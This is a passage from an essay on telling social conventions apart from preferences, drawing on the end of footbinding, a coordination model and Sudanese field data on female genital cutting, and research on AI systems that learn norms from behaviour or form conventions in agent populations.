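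Footbinding lasted about a thousand years, and a ban by the Manchu rulers in 1665 failed completely. From 1874 onward, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered because it gave unbound daughters someone to marry. Mackie cites data from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where the share with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. (The figures presumably describe girls of each period, since a woman whose feet were bound in childhood could not fully undo it.)

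We would expect such a rapid end if each family bound feet only because others did. But the fall of the empire, a national ban in 1912 and new jobs for women came in the same decades. Mackie considers and rejects modernization as an explanation for the end of footbinding. One district's figures cannot rule it out, though his argument also draws on the long failure of earlier bans.

A simple model, which development agencies have used in programs against genital cutting, makes the argument precise. A successful marriage brings a family a benefit b, and cutting a daughter has a cost c that is smaller than b. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both have the same practice. If a share q of families cut, a family that cuts expects qb − c, and one that does not expects (1 − q)b. Cutting is therefore the better choice for a family if

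q > (b + c)/(2b).

With b = 10 and c = 4, every family gets 6 if all cut and 10 if none do, and the threshold is 70%. If 80% of families cut, cutting gives a family 4 on average and not cutting gives 2, so the remaining families start to cut. If 60% cut, cutting gives 2 and not cutting gives 4, so the custom disappears. A program that persuades enough families to stop at the same time can therefore end the custom for good, and many programs hold public ceremonies at which families declare that they have stopped.

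### A test in 45 Sudanese communities

The model predicts that either nearly every family in a community cuts its daughters or nearly none does. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this in the Sudanese state of Gezira (*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, 2015). Their manuscript *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* describes the methods.

Because parents may not answer honestly, the researchers used the medical examination that girls receive on entering primary school. Families in Gezira apply henna to a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces stay on the toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls, nearly all those entering school in 45 communities, and doctors asked each girl whether and when she had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

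One community had a rate of 100%. The other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from communities that did not. The researchers compared three statistical models by a score that rewards fit and penalizes complexity, where lower is better:

| Model of the communities | Score |
|---|---|
| All have the same rate | 433.6 |
| Two types, with a high and a low rate | 320.1 |
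| Each has its own rate | 269.8 |

Coordination could be hidden if a community contained separate marriage pools, one that cuts and one that does not. The researchers extended the theory to allow this and found that a stable mixture within a community was still impossible. They also measured the attitudes of 2,260 adults by how quickly they associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive and negative words. Two competing norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one.

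Efferson and colleagues do not conclude that marriage prospects are irrelevant. In every community, some adults said their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. They argue instead that cutting families are not collectively trapped, since they often live next door to families who do not cut. In a University of Zurich statement, Vogt warns that public declarations may attract families who were already inclined to stop and have little effect on the others.

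### What the test leaves open

One reply is that families may coordinate on something other than marriage. In a 2011 study in Senegal and the Gambia, Bettina Shell-Duncan and co-authors found that cutting was usually only indirectly related to marriage, and that it served mainly to admit a girl to a network of older women who had been cut. *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting* (Wander and Shell-Duncan, 2020) describes the coordination model in terms of the social costs of being uncut, which need not come from the marriage market. Women's networks may not coincide with communities, but if each network had settled on either cutting or not cutting, the attitude scores in Gezira should still have formed two clusters.

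Another reply is that families may differ in how they value cutting itself, for example because some believe that their religion requires it. Then a wish to match others need not push a community to an extreme. Suppose that in each community the cost of cutting, c, is spread evenly over a range of 20 units, with negative values for families who want it for its own sake, and that b is 4. Each community then has only one equilibrium:

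| Average cost of cutting in the community | Share who cut | Share if marriage did not depend on cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −3 | 75% | 65% |

Communities with slightly different average costs would show a continuous range of rates, as in Gezira, although every family gains from matching its neighbors. A community could have two stable equilibria only if b were above 10. Like the radio stations and the smokers in earlier sections, families can influence one another without producing more than one stable equilibrium.

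The evidence from Gezira therefore counts strongly against the trap but only weakly against social influence. This matters for policy because, with b at 4, the cutting rate would return to its previous level after a program that persuaded families to stop for one year. Changing what families believe about cutting would have a lasting effect, which their wish to match one another would amplify.

### When people come to value a convention

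One objection is that the distinction between conventions and preferences breaks down over time because people become attached to what they do. Experiments in *How history and convention create norms* (Guala and Mittone, 2010) support this. Participants tended to treat an established convention as something they ought to follow, which stabilized their behavior when incentives changed.

The objection is right about people's present payoffs. If Swedes in 1955 had grown fond of driving on the left, ending the custom would have been a real loss to them, and an account of the reform should include it. But an attachment people acquire by following one custom is weak evidence of what they would want after following another. Losing it is a burden of the transition, borne by the people who have to change and not by those who grow up afterward.

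Footbinding shows that people's attachment to a convention may be a poor predictor of whether it will last. Chinese men associated bound feet with high status and erotic appeal, and parents considered them beautiful, yet the practice ended in Tinghsien within about a generation. A survey of tastes in 1889 would have found strong support for footbinding and no sign that it would end.

Measuring attitudes at one time also cannot show what caused them. In Gezira, Sudan, people in communities with higher rates of female genital cutting had more positive associations with cut girls. Families there may cut because they value the practice, or they may have come to value it because the people around them cut.

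### Evidence that separates the two

Several kinds of evidence can help, each with its own weakness:

- Similar groups may follow different practices. This suggests a convention, especially if people who move from one group to another adopt the local practice, as drivers do at Dover. The groups may also differ in ways the researcher cannot see, like the two schools with different shops nearby.
- A group may switch quickly while its circumstances stay the same. A slow change is harder to interpret, since habits, incomes and beliefs can all change in the meantime.
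- People may choose differently when they can decide together. If parents who bound their daughters' feet gave up the practice once enough others had promised to, they had preferred the alternative all along. The researcher still has to rule out that only parents who were already willing made the promise.
- People can vote on a collective outcome or put a price on it, as the students did. The question must separate the outcome from the cost of getting there, which the Swedish referendum did not.

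The last kind comes closest to measuring w − z, but it relies on people imagining a world they may never have seen. A student who has always had social media may overestimate or underestimate how much they would like life without it. When a group has actually switched, researchers can compare what people predicted with how they felt afterward, though by then some will have grown attached to the new custom.

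### Machines that learn norms from behavior

An AI system that learns from human behavior can make the same mistake. Suppose an engineer infers a reward function from the behavior of drivers in Germany. The data fit both a reward for keeping right and a reward for driving on the side that others use. In Britain, a car that optimized the first reward would drive into oncoming traffic.

One response is to represent norms separately from preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, argues that preferences are a poor summary of human values. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected could agree on. In another 2024 paper, Ninell Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that model others as pursuing their own desires within a shared set of rules. The agents infer those rules from how others follow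 or break them.

This helps only if the observations distinguish a rule from a desire. If nobody picks fruit from a certain tree, there may be a rule against it or the fruit may taste bad. Seeing someone go hungry next to the tree, or be fined for picking the fruit, is better evidence of a rule.

Inferring the right rule does not show whether people want it. A system that had learned the norms of Riyadh by watching households would probably have overestimated, as most men there did, how much men disapproved of wives working outside the home. It might then have advised a couple on that basis and helped to keep the custom in place.

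Groups of AI systems can also develop conventions. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had pairs of language-model agents repeatedly choose names and rewarded them for choosing the same one. Whole populations settled on a shared name without central direction. They settled on some names more often than others, even when agents showed no bias toward those names in individual tests. Inferring an agent's preferences from its group's convention would therefore be a mistake here too.
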